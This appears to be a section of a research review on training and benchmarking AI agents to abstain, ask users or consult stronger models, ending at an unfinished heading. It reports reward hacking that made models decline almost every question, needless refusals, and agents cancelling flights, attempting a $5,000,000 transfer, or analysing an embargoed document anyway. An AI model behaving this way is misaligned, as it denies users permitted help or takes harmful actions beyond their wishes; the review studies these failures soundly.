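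Liu and colleagues call the result of the fixed reward reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits the reward instead of learning the task. The model did learn to answer fewer questions, but a fixed reward of 0.5 for declining makes declining the better choice whenever the model is more likely to be wrong than right, and even the best 3B version was right on only 45% of questions. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, the cautious version scores 14.3 points per 100 questions, BAPO scores 6.4 and the version that always answers scores −9.8. BAPO beats the cautious version only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.64 of the reward for a right answer, so how much caution is excessive depends on how serious errors are in a given product.

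Training a model to decline questions can also make it less accurate. Liu and colleagues used supervised training on correct answers and justified refusals, and the 7B model's accuracy fell to about 22%, from 41% for the untrained model with search. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a fixed reward of only 0.05 for declining, and it declined 99.9% of questions.

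The way GRPO normalizes rewards probably explains why such a small reward for refusing did so much damage. Suppose 2 of 16 early attempts are refusals and the other 14 are wrong answers. After step 3, each refusal has an advantage of +2.65. A reward of 0.5 would give the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. Whenever no attempt is right and some are refusals, even a tiny reward pushes the model towards refusing as strongly as a large one would.

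Zhang and colleagues' remedy, abstention-aware training, sets a separate reward for declining each question. They measure how often an earlier version of the model gets the question right, p, counting anything below 5% as 5%. The starting reward for declining is 1 − p^γ, where γ, the "courage" factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose. With γ = 0.2, declining earns 0.45 on a question the model gets right 5% of the time and 0.13 on one it gets right half the time. With this γ, the agent should decline when its chance of being right is below about 25%. The software lowers the reward if the model declines more often than expected and raises it if it declines too rarely.

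The best-performing model had first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, GPT-oss-120b. The table shows averages across HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| Set per question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

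Setting the reward per question gave 4 more right answers per 100 than a fixed reward of 0.2, with almost the same number of errors. This is good evidence that the model learned which questions to decline, not just how many. However, Zhang and colleagues report results for the best value of γ they tried, on the same tests they used to compare the values. They also removed from training all the questions that the model always failed, which are the clearest cases for declining.

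Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had less predictable effects. When such questions made up 30% of the data, a model trained from scratch declined 52% of the test questions, but one that was first trained to imitate the stronger model declined only 2%.

Neither experiment sent the declined questions to a stronger model or a person, but the results indicate what doing so could gain. Per 100 questions, BAPO's 7B version declines 13.6 and gets about 1.1 fewer right than the version that always answers. A helper that correctly answered one in twelve of the declined questions would make up the difference. If the always-answering version instead handed over 13.6 questions at random, it would lose about 7 right answers, and the helper would have to get more than half of those questions right to make up for them.

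### Waiting for enough evidence

An agent can also fail by answering before it has searched enough. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) studied this in visual puzzles and simulated tasks. In one puzzle, an object is under one of four cups. If the agent lifts two and finds both empty, a guess between the other two will be right half the time. When the reward is for right answers, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search.

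The simulator has the rules of the puzzle built in, so it can calculate the exact probability of each answer given what the agent has seen. Training with verifiable beliefs uses these probabilities to score every action. With two cups left, lifting another scores about 0 and guessing scores about −7.4, even if the guess is right. Before each action, the agent also writes down which answers it considers possible, but the main version of the reward does not depend on what it writes.

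Sin and colleagues trained three models, Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, on HiddenGames, a set of seven puzzles and search tasks. They also tested the models on two benchmarks not used in training. Pro-Worlds shows a large picture through a small movable window, and RoboQuest simulates a robot in a kitchen. The figures are averages over the three models.

| Benchmark | Right: untrained | Right: GRPO, right answers only | Right: verifiable beliefs | Steps: untrained | Steps: verifiable beliefs |
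|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 24.7% | 26.8% | 38.6% | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Pro-Worlds | 17.4% | 15.1% | 30.2% | 9.4 | 31.6 |
| RoboQuest | 34.7% | 32.0% | 59.3% | 4.4 | 9.4 |

GRPO with the usual reward hardly helped. One reason is that all the attempts in 19% to 53% of its groups, depending on the model, received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups. The new reward scores individual actions and rarely had this problem.

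The trained agents did better because they answered later. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than the untrained agents', and each step added about as much information as before training. The untrained agents often answered while their own notes still listed several possibilities, an example of the gap between recognition and action. When the evidence was insufficient and the notes listed several answers, they answered on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2%.

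Training an agent to describe its uncertainty accurately did not have this effect. In a smaller run with Qwen3-VL-4B, Sin and colleagues rewarded only the accuracy of the notes. The model scored 24.6% on HiddenGames, the same as an untrained model that wrote notes, and its score on RoboQuest fell from 34.0% to 19.7%.

A much simpler method achieved part of the gain. The test software rejected each agent's first answer and asked the agent to check its evidence. This raised the untrained models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest, but by less than 2 points on the other benchmarks.

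These agents learned to wait for evidence but did not learn to give up when no more was coming. They ended 19% of HiddenGames episodes without an answer, almost all of them in MineSweeper, compared with 7% for the untrained models. In more than half of Qwen3-VL-4B's unanswered MineSweeper games, the last ten turns added no evidence. Wrong answers given despite sufficient evidence also rose, from 2–4% of all episodes to 10–15%, because the agents misread what they had seen.

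### Small models and familiar tools

All the reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. SMART tested models with up to 70 billion, and at that size accuracy rose by only 2.5 points in maths and 3 points on current facts over the best untrained baseline. These experiments don't show whether the same training would help larger models less or more. It could help less because a larger model knows more and may already judge its own knowledge better, or it could help more if the model is better at reading evidence.

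The search tools were also simpler than the live web. AdaSearch, BAPO, SAAS and abstention-aware training all searched a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Lin and colleagues repeated AdaSearch with a different search method and got similar results, but they retrained the model with it, so they didn't test whether a trained model could switch to a new method. SMART did transfer to new questions, though with the kinds of tool the model had trained with. On MINTQA, which includes recent and obscure facts, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 29.9%, while its tool calls per question fell from 4.03 to 1.06.

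A model that has learned when Wikipedia helps may misjudge when a company database or a human specialist would help, because the value of a call depends on which tool or person the model calls. Training with verifiable beliefs offers the best evidence of transfer, since the robot tasks involve actions, such as weighing parcels, that the training puzzles did not. But this training needs a simulator with known rules, and nobody can calculate the exact probability that a web page has settled a question.

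None of these six experiments trained an agent both to start searching only when it needs to and to give up when searching fails. An airline's agent would need to do both, and to recognize when it has found enough.

### Equal closed-book accuracy

An experiment could measure how much a model gains by acting on what it doesn't know if it compared a version that abstains with one that guesses. Both would need the same closed-book accuracy, the share of questions they answer correctly from memory. None of these six studies makes that comparison. BAPO and its always-answering counterpart start from the same model, but they may not remember equally much after training. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the share of questions an agent could answer from memory nearly doubled in 200 training steps.

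Lin and colleagues come closest, with two versions of Qwen2.5-7B that each answer 27.6% of questions correctly from memory. One never searches, and the other always searches, which raises its score to 39.4%. The comparison shows how much search adds for models with equal knowledge, but neither version ever abstains or decides whether to search. A cleaner test would compare an abstaining version with a guessing version that scores the same without search, allow both the same number of searches, and give both the same helper for the questions they hand on.

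## Tests in which the right move is to stop or ask

Most of the experiments described so far used questions whose answers were somewhere in the search collection. Such questions can't test whether an agent recognizes when no search or person can supply an answer, because an agent that never gives up loses no points. Suppose two agents each get 70 of 100 answerable questions right, but one always answers and the other stops when no answer is available. If the test adds 100 unanswerable questions, the first agent gets all of them wrong, while the second may get most of them right by stopping.

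To measure how often an agent stops or asks when it should, researchers have written questions that nobody can answer, removed details that only the user knows, and taken away tools that a task requires.

### Unanswerable questions

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some ask about things nobody knows yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Others rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or lack context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). For each type, the set also includes similar answerable questions, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. Nine models answered the questions without search, then again with up to ten searches of Wikipedia. Saying "I don't know", pointing out the problem and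 asking for clarification all counted as abstaining.

With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these as relative changes, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss.

Most of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of correct abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2's rate rose slightly. The table gives averages for those eight.

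| Type of question | Right answers: no search | Right answers: search | Correct abstentions: no search | Correct abstentions: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 43.6% | 62.0% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | 54.2% | 66.4% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing context | 76.4% | 83.6% | 27.1% | 23.2% |

Search reduced abstention by about 4 points on each of two question types, but did not reduce it on the third, questions about the unknown. Even without a search tool, the models failed nearly three-quarters of the questions with missing context, so search caused only a small part of the failures on those questions.

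A fall of 2.5 points is about 15 questions per model. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human graders 84% of the time, so the fall is small compared with the possible grading error. However, it appeared in seven of the eight models. If a right answer and a correct abstention are worth the same, search was worthwhile for these models unless more than about 84% of the questions were unanswerable.

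Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that abstaining was a valid response had a larger effect than the search tool. When Xie and colleagues did this with six of the models, correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstention instead raised correct abstention to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%.

GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on a final unanswerable question when the earlier questions in the conversation were answerable, but not when they were unanswerable. A customer service agent that has just handled eight routine questions may therefore be more likely to guess at a ninth that it cannot answer.

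### Evidence that a question has no answer

People write far more about known facts than about gaps in knowledge. A search for the winner of the 2030 World Cup returns many pages about the tournament, but few that explain why the question has no answer yet. Xie and colleagues call such explanations negative evidence. They made up only 13% to 22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions.

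They grouped the unanswerable questions by what the search had returned. When every relevant document seemed to support an answer, the six models abstained correctly about 17% of the time, on average. The rate was 50% when supporting documents at least equalled negative ones, 76% when negative documents were in the majority, and 92% when all were negative. (The column labels in the published table appear to be swapped, and these figures correct for that.)

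This pattern doesn't prove that negative documents caused the abstentions. A question with an obvious false premise may be both easier for a model to reject and more likely to have a page correcting it. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial negative documents per question to the collection, correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the search engine ranked the new documents too low, or that misleading ones outnumbered them.

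### The cost of a right response

To measure wasted searching, Xie and colleagues calculate the number of tokens used per correct response:

cost of a question = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

The cost per correct response is the total cost divided by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions. If a model writes 100 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches once per question, the cost per question is 900. If 60% of its responses are correct, the cost per correct response is 1,500.

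The nine models' average cost was 382 without search and 765 with it. Since one search adds 500 to the cost of a question, those figures imply fewer than one search per question on average, so repeated searching was not typical in the main test. It was more of a problem for a deep research system based on o4-mini, which used about 38,900 per correct response. Searching a noisy collection of web pages instead of Wikipedia multiplied the cost by 3.6 for six models, but they abstained correctly just as often, so extra searching doesn't always make a model less willing to stop.

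When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from zero to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at a limit of about seven and then levelled off, while correct abstention kept falling. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.5 points (about three questions) and reduced correct abstention by only 1.2 points (about seven questions), but it nearly tripled the cost per correct response.

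The measure can't show whether a search was worth making. Never searching scored twice as well as having search available, although it produced fewer correct responses. A wrong answer also counts the same as a needless refusal.

### Enough evidence to answer

After a search, an agent has to judge whether the text it found is sufficient to answer the question. Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Context*, used a language model to label retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did well when the text was sufficient, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Insufficient text sometimes still helped, because it supplied a fact that the model could combine with what it already knew. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the label and the model's confidence to decide when to abstain, rather than abstaining whenever the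 text was insufficient. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share it got right by 2% to 10%.

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, applied a similar test to each step of a search. Their benchmark, SeekBench, gives each set of results one point if it is clear and one if it is sufficient. An ideal agent answers when the results earn both points and keeps searching otherwise. For example, a clear list of Friday's flights that doesn't show which have free seats would get one point, so the agent should search again. Shao and colleagues call this calibration, though it concerns the evidence an agent has found rather than the confidence it states.

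Three experts labelled 190 runs with more than 1,800 steps. They agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and GPT-5 agreed with them at 0.75. Shao and colleagues then used language models to label 28,493 runs on seven sets of questions. Agents trained with reinforcement learning were good at gathering evidence but weaker at reasoning from it.

SeekBench can detect an agent that answers too early, but not one that should give up. Every run ends with an answer, and the benchmark's ideal agent would keep searching until it ran out of turns, even for something that can't be known yet, such as the winner of the 2030 World Cup. The benchmark also counts an agent as having recovered from poor search results if its final answer is right, even if the agent never found sufficient evidence and guessed.

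### Ambiguities that search cannot settle

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, which tests whether agents notice mid-search that only the user can clear up an ambiguity. It has 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 points at which the agent should ask the user.

The ambiguous questions are clear questions with details removed. One originally asked about a work by the studio Pathea Games that had won the bronze prize in a named competition. The new version mentioned only that it "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. The next steps ask about the game's predecessor and that predecessor's publisher, so an agent that picks the wrong title can complete them without seeing any sign of its error. If the agent asks a relevant question, a user simulated by Gemini 3 Flash supplies the missing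 detail.

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro did best, getting 43.1% of final answers right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 40.8%. On clear questions, Doubao scored 71.4% and Gemini 81.0%. Doubao asked only 0.84 clarifying questions per task, though tasks have 2.2 ambiguous points on average. Some runs went wrong before reaching every ambiguous point.

Tao and colleagues also compared what the agents did at 146 ambiguous points that nine models all reached. The counts below combine the nine models and are calculated from the published percentages.

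| What the agent did | Cases | Resolved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Searched at most three times, never asked | 412 | 230 (56%) |
| Searched more than three times, never asked | 462 | 236 (51%) |
| Searched, then asked | 426 | 401 (94%) |

Tao and colleagues conclude that repeated searching often does worse than guessing directly. The difference appeared in eight of the nine models, but it is small enough to be chance, and their "direct guesses" could include up to three searches. The agents also chose how long to search, so they may have searched longer when the ambiguity was harder. Still, the agents gained nothing visible from the extra searches. They were right about half the time, the same as picking at random between two candidates.

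The advantage of asking is much larger, and differences in difficulty probably can't explain a gap of about 40 points. But the test guarantees that the user knows the missing detail and will provide it. A real user may be slow to reply or misremember the detail.

Reminding the agents that a request might be ambiguous raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%, but it didn't help every model. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions after the reminder, yet its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. Noticing an ambiguity and asking a good question about it are separate skills. About 95% of Qwen3.6-Max's questions were about the right detail, but it asked only one question per 14 tasks.

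### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

An agent could do well on ambiguous or impossible tasks by objecting to everything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by pairing each task that an agent should decline with a nearly identical one that it should carry out. The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 simulated software environments, and an agent scores only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

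In one pair, the user asks the agent to find the boarding pass for booking STN-48291 in an inbox and save the attached ticket. The second version leaves out the booking code, and the inbox contains several boarding passes. The agent passes the first version if it saves the ticket without objecting, and the second if it saves nothing and asks which booking the user means. Software checks whether the agent used the tool that saves files, and GPT-5.4 judges whether its reply was an objection or a question. In about half of the pairs the user only wants information, so GPT-5.4 alone decides whether the agent passes.

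The missing booking code is one of eight triggers for abstention. The scores below are averages over the 17 models tested.

| Trigger | Example | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | The tool for a required eligibility check is gone | 67% |
| Tool failure | A search tool returns an error every time | 56% |
| Risk found during the task | A record turns out to be confidential | 55% |
| Missing detail | The booking code is absent | 51% |
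| Ambiguous action | "Finalize" could mean save an email or send it | 39% |
| High stakes | The request includes deleting all the user's documents | 36% |
| Conflicting constraints | The user wants a nonstop flight with at least one stop | 33% |
| Conflicting evidence | A location log contradicts itself | 28% |

A missing tool was the easiest trigger for the models to handle. Contradictions were the hardest, perhaps because an agent can satisfy one half of a contradictory request and ignore the other. Whether the trigger was visible from the start or appeared during the task made no clear difference.

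Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 59.5%, effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini passed 90.5% of the tasks that should be carried out but only 65.4% of those that should be declined, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%, respectively. The average pass rates across all the models were 80.6% and 59.1%.

### Acting first and objecting afterwards

The agents could fail to abstain in three ways, which affect the user differently. The boarding pass example illustrates each one, and the shares are out of all the tasks that an agent should have declined.

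| What the agent does | What it tells the user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saves nothing | Asks which booking | 59.9% |
| Saves nothing | Neither asks nor objects | 17.8% |
| Saves one of the tickets | Reports success | 19.7% |
| Saves one of the tickets | Objects that the booking is unclear | 2.6% |

The last combination is rare but can be the most harmful, because the model objects only after it has acted. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook under conditions that contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight and then pointed out the contradiction, leaving the user without a flight. GPT-5.1 acted before objecting on 10.1% of the tasks that involved a change and should have been declined, and GPT-5.2 did so on 8.6%.

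In these cases the agent recognized the problem, but too late for that to help. A developer can guard against this by requiring a check before the agent uses any tool that makes a permanent change.

Sometimes only the simulation's setup prevented harm. GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all tried to transfer $5,000,000 from a personal account, but the transfers failed because the account held only $4,825.33. A test that checked only the final balance would have counted these attempts as safe.

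Liu and colleagues examined when each failure happened for the three triggers that appear only during a task. In 74% of the failures, the trigger had already appeared in a tool's output and the agent continued anyway. In 23%, the agent never reached the trigger, and in 3% it acted before the trigger appeared. They conclude that most failures happen because agents don't comply with a warning, rather than because they don't notice it.

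But a model can receive information in a tool's output without understanding it. One location log put the user in two places about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes, and none of the models examined noticed that this was impossible on foot. By contrast, GPT-5.4 stated that a document was confidential and under embargo, then analysed it anyway. The 74% counts both failures equally, although better comprehension would prevent the first and only more caution would prevent the second.

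### Whether abstention is separate from task skill

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the general ability to solve tasks, so making agents better at tasks won't by itself teach them when to stop. Their main evidence is that passing one half of a pair hardly predicts passing the other, with a within-model correlation that averages −0.10. If the halves were fully independent, the average model would pass both about 48% of the time, close to the actual 46%.

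However, the first half is a poor measure of skill. An agent passes it by taking the required action without objecting, and the test doesn't check how well it does the rest of the task. All 17 models passed 36% of these tasks, so those tasks don't separate strong models from weak ones. Greater willingness to act also raises the score on this half and lowers it on the other, which could hide a real benefit of skill on both.

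A further analysis by Liu and colleagues separates willingness from the ability to tell the two halves apart. It uses the measure d′ from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of objections when the agent should object) − z(share when it should not)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that objects equally often in both cases has a d′ of zero, however cautious it is. The shares below are calculated from the published results.

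| Model | Objects when it should | Objects when it should not | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 15% | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 23% | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 9% | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 19% | 1.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46% | 5% | 1.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 6% | 2.06 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than GPT-4o in both columns, so caution alone doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.5 objected less often than GPT-5 when an objection was warranted, but it made far fewer needless objections and distinguished the two cases better overall. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5, so the improvement was not steady. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more willing to act than V3.2 but hardly better at telling the two cases apart.

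The results therefore support the narrower claim that a model can be good at completing tasks and still bad at stopping. To show that the two abilities are independent, researchers would need to compare d′ with a separate measure of skill. The newest models in AgentAbstain and DiscoBench date from the first half of 2026, so their scores don't show how much the strongest models of December 2026 have improved.

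The instructions given to an agent changed its score by more than the gap between most models. Liu and colleagues added a policy telling the agent to check for contradictions, missing details and risky actions, and to ask or refuse if it found any. Gemini 3 Flash's score for both halves rose from 40.1% to 62.9%, above the best result in the main test. Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 59.1% to 51.2%, because it objected to 41% of the tasks it should have carried out. Liu and colleagues wrote the policy with the eight triggers in mind, so a developer who doesn't know what will go wrong should expect a smaller gain. Gemini 3 Flash scored 55.6% with a single general sentence permitting questions and refusals.

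### From one decision to a whole conversation

AgentAbstain ends as soon as the agent objects, so it measures whether the agent recognized a problem but not whether asking solved it. Other tests differ in how much of the task they include.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) gives a model a request and a list of tools, then tests whether it chooses correctly between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and saying that the tools can't fulfill the request. Grading is easy because the right choice is known and no other model has to interpret the reply. But the model takes no action, so the test can't detect an agent that cancels a flight before asking the user.

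CAR-bench tests a text version of an in-car voice assistant over whole conversations. According to *TRACE* (2026), a language model plays the driver, and the agent has 58 tools and must follow 19 rules. Some tasks are ordinary. In others, the researchers remove a tool, one of its settings or its result, and the agent has to admit that it can't do what the driver wants. A third group contains ambiguous requests, which the agent should resolve itself if it can and take to the driver only if necessary. This makes CAR-bench stricter than AgentAbstain about needless questions, because an agent fails if it asks the driver for something it could find in the car's own data. According to *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), an agent must also leave the car in the right state, use the tools correctly and obey the rules to pass.

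CAR-bench runs every task several times and reports both the share of tasks the agent completes on every run and the share it completes at least once. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of three independent runs, it succeeds on all three 51% of the time and on at least one 99% of the time. The first figure matters more to a driver, who can't choose the best of three attempts.

Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on AgentAbstain three times, which allows the same comparison. Of the 251 pairs with usable results, GPT-5.5 passed 113 (45%) in all three runs and 163 (65%) in at least one, so its result varied between runs on one pair in five. Its score in a single run was about 53%.

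### Built scenarios and model judges

Researchers who build a scenario know what the agent should do because they created the problem. Comparing paired scenarios that differ in one detail also shows that this detail caused a change in behaviour, which a product's logs could not show. However, language models generated AgentAbstain's tasks and environments, and some of the problems may be clearer or stranger than those that real users cause. Human reviewers rated 92% to 98% of the sampled pairs as well designed, so some of an agent's "needless" objections may be reasonable responses to the few flawed tasks.

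The judge is less of a concern for AgentAbstain than for the over-searching study. The verdicts of the judge, GPT-5.4, differed from those of the majority of human reviewers on 4 of 200 replies, and on 2 of 80 in a second check with outside reviewers. However, its instructions included a hint about whether the agent should act or abstain, which could pull doubtful verdicts towards a pass. Judge models from other companies gave the same verdict on 92% to 97% of replies, but they had the same instructions, so this doesn't rule out the effect. Changing the judge also reversed the order of the top two models.

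These scores are a limited guide to how an agent would perform in a product, because half of AgentAbstain's tasks call for abstention. On the shopping platform described earlier, the share was about 24% for one agent and under 2% for another. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests call for abstention and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaves as it did in the test. It would object to about 14 of those 20, but also to about 55 of the other 980, so four in five of its objections would be needless. Claude Opus 4.7 would correctly object to about 16 requests and needlessly to about 184.

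## What released products and usage data show

In several released products, the model decides when it needs help, whereas in a benchmark the researchers who build it decide. In April 2026 Anthropic launched the advisor tool, which lets a cheaper model, the executor, consult a stronger one, the advisor, partway through a task.

### How the advisor tool works

According to Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the cheaper model, called the executor, does all the work, including every tool call and the final answer. When it reaches a decision it can't reasonably make, it calls the advisor, which replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The advice is usually 400 to 700 tokens long, so the executor still writes most of the text.

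According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, the executor chooses only when to call the advisor, and Anthropic's server then sends the advisor the whole conversation. Because the executor doesn't write a question, it can get useful advice even when it can't describe what is wrong, but only if it makes the call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has no setting that caps or forces these calls, so a user who wants more of them has to ask for them in the instructions.

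### The published gains

Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5, its smallest model at the time, on the 1,266 web research questions of BrowseComp. Haiku answered 19.7% correctly on its own and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, attempted 300 programming problems from SWE-bench Multilingual five times each. With Opus as its advisor, its success rate was 2.7 percentage points higher than on its own, and each task cost 11.9% less.

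The two Sonnet runs differed in more than the advisor. Sonnet could reason at length before acting when it ran without the advisor, but the run with the advisor had this feature switched off and included extra instructions for coding. Some of the saving may therefore come from shorter reasoning, and some of the gain may come from the instructions. The Haiku comparison is cleaner, because neither run used extended reasoning and Haiku didn't get the coding instructions. Anthropic ran all these tests and sells all three models.

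Later models show a similar trade-off. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* puts Sonnet 5 with a Fable 5 advisor within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, at 63% of the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* puts the score at about 92% of Fable 5's, with roughly one consultation per task. These figures don't show how much the advice added, because they compare the pair with Fable 5 and not with Sonnet 5 alone.

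None of these results measures how well the executor chose when to ask the advisor, because a model with an advisor may beat the same model without one even if it asks at random times.

### Reminding a model to ask

According to Anthropic, executors tend to consult the advisor too rarely in some fields, particularly coding. One remedy is for the developer's software to add a reminder when the executor hasn't called the advisor in its first turn. The reminder instructs the executor to call the advisor now if the task involves a difficult design decision or a possible failure it hasn't ruled out.

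| Executor | Effect of the reminder on tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | About 7 points higher |
| Sonnet | No measurable effect |
| Opus | Slightly lower |

When reminded, Haiku called the advisor immediately in 98% of attempts and Sonnet in 74%, but Sonnet gained nothing measurable from it. Sonnet may already have been asking when advice was useful, or the reminder may have replaced a good later call with a poor early one. On tasks where the executor normally first called the advisor at turn 7 or later, a reminder before turn 2 was associated with a loss of 3 to 4 points. The conversation contains little for the advisor to read that early.

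Advice helps an executor less when the executor is nearly as capable as its advisor, so Opus has less to gain than Haiku from an extra call. The differences between models therefore don't necessarily mean that Opus is better at noticing when it is stuck.

Anthropic also offers a stricter instruction for Haiku when it is used mostly for coding. Haiku must consult the advisor before its first change, even a one-line edit, as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". A close variant raised Haiku's pass rate on an internal coding test by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on 1,266 web research questions by about 4 points. With Opus, a similar rule added 7 to 10 points on tasks where the model had consulted the advisor too rarely. It had almost no net effect on a mixed set of tasks because it also caused needless calls.

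On coding tasks, then, a rule that required no self-knowledge did better than Haiku's own judgement. The rule relied instead on the developer knowing that the task was coding and not research. Timing is another reason not to wait for a model to notice that it is stuck. According to Anthropic's suggested instructions, the advisor helps most on the first call, before the executor has settled on an approach. An executor that asked only when stuck would miss that moment, even if it always recognized being stuck.

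### Who should decide when to consult

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter et al., 2026) compared several ways of timing the calls. Gemini 3 Flash did the work and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave advice, at most four times per task. The table shows results on 50 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs.

| Who or what decides when to consult | Calls per task | Tasks solved | Cost |
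|---|---|---|---|
| Flash alone, no advisor | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| The agent's coordinating model | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| Chance | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| Every opportunity, up to four calls | – | 34.0% | $21.39 |
| Rules based on Anthropic's advice | 2.75 | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| Learned policy (ARIA) | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Pro alone, doing all the work | – | 62.0% | $45.90 |

ARIA, the learned policy, is a small table separate from both models. It distinguishes 24 situations, based on how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the advisor has already given advice. For each situation, ARIA estimated from training tasks whether consulting the advisor or not consulting it led to the better result, after subtracting a penalty for each call. It doesn't use the model's confidence. On the software tasks, more than half of its calls came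 just before the agent delivered its work.

The coordinating model could read the full record of the task, but it asked for advice less than once in every two tasks, and 77% of its requests came in the final third of the work. It solved about as many tasks as asking at random times did, while making only a sixth as many calls. This is probably because its calls were better timed, though the first piece of advice on a task may also help more than the third. Its main problem seems to have been that it asked too rarely.

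The coordinating model's decisions about when to consult worked better in customer service. On 40 telecom support tasks from τ²-bench, Flash alone succeeded 72.5% of the time. When the coordinating model chose when to consult, success rose to 87.5% at a cost of $6.16. Consulting at every opportunity achieved the same success rate but cost $9.01. ARIA reached 93.3% for $7.77.

The limit of four calls put compulsory consultation at a disadvantage on the software tasks, because an agent that asks at every opportunity may have no calls left for the final check. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, compulsory consultation solved 54.7% of these tasks, more than ARIA, but as with search, the accuracy was expensive, at about $28. On the support tasks, raising the limit lowered the success rate. ARIA's lead over the fixed rules is also uncertain. It was only 10 attempts out of 150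 on the software tasks, and ARIA and the fixed rules performed equally on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

Agents sometimes ignored advice even when it was well timed. A language model sorted the failed attempts by main cause, and people checked a sample. Ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's failures on the software tasks, and of 71% when consultation was compulsory with a limit of ten. It was not the main cause of any failure when the coordinating model had asked for the advice itself. Agents may be more likely to use advice they have requested, but this group also received much less advice to ignore.

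### Choosing a model before the task starts

RouteLLM, a router in the same experiment, solved 30.0% of the software tasks for $25.03. Assigning tasks to the two models at random would have solved about 35% for the same cost. On the support tasks, RouteLLM solved 88.3%, compared with about 79% for a random split at equal cost. A customer's first message may show how hard the problem is, while a programmer often finds out only after looking at the code.

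AutoMix, a cascade in which the small model checks its own answer, solved 52.0% of the software tasks for $59.68. It cost more than the large model alone and solved fewer tasks. In a long task, a failed first attempt can cost almost as much as a successful one. RouteLLM and AutoMix are research methods that Sowietzki and colleagues ran on benchmarks, so their results are only a rough guide to routers in commercial products.

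### How often Claude Code stops to ask

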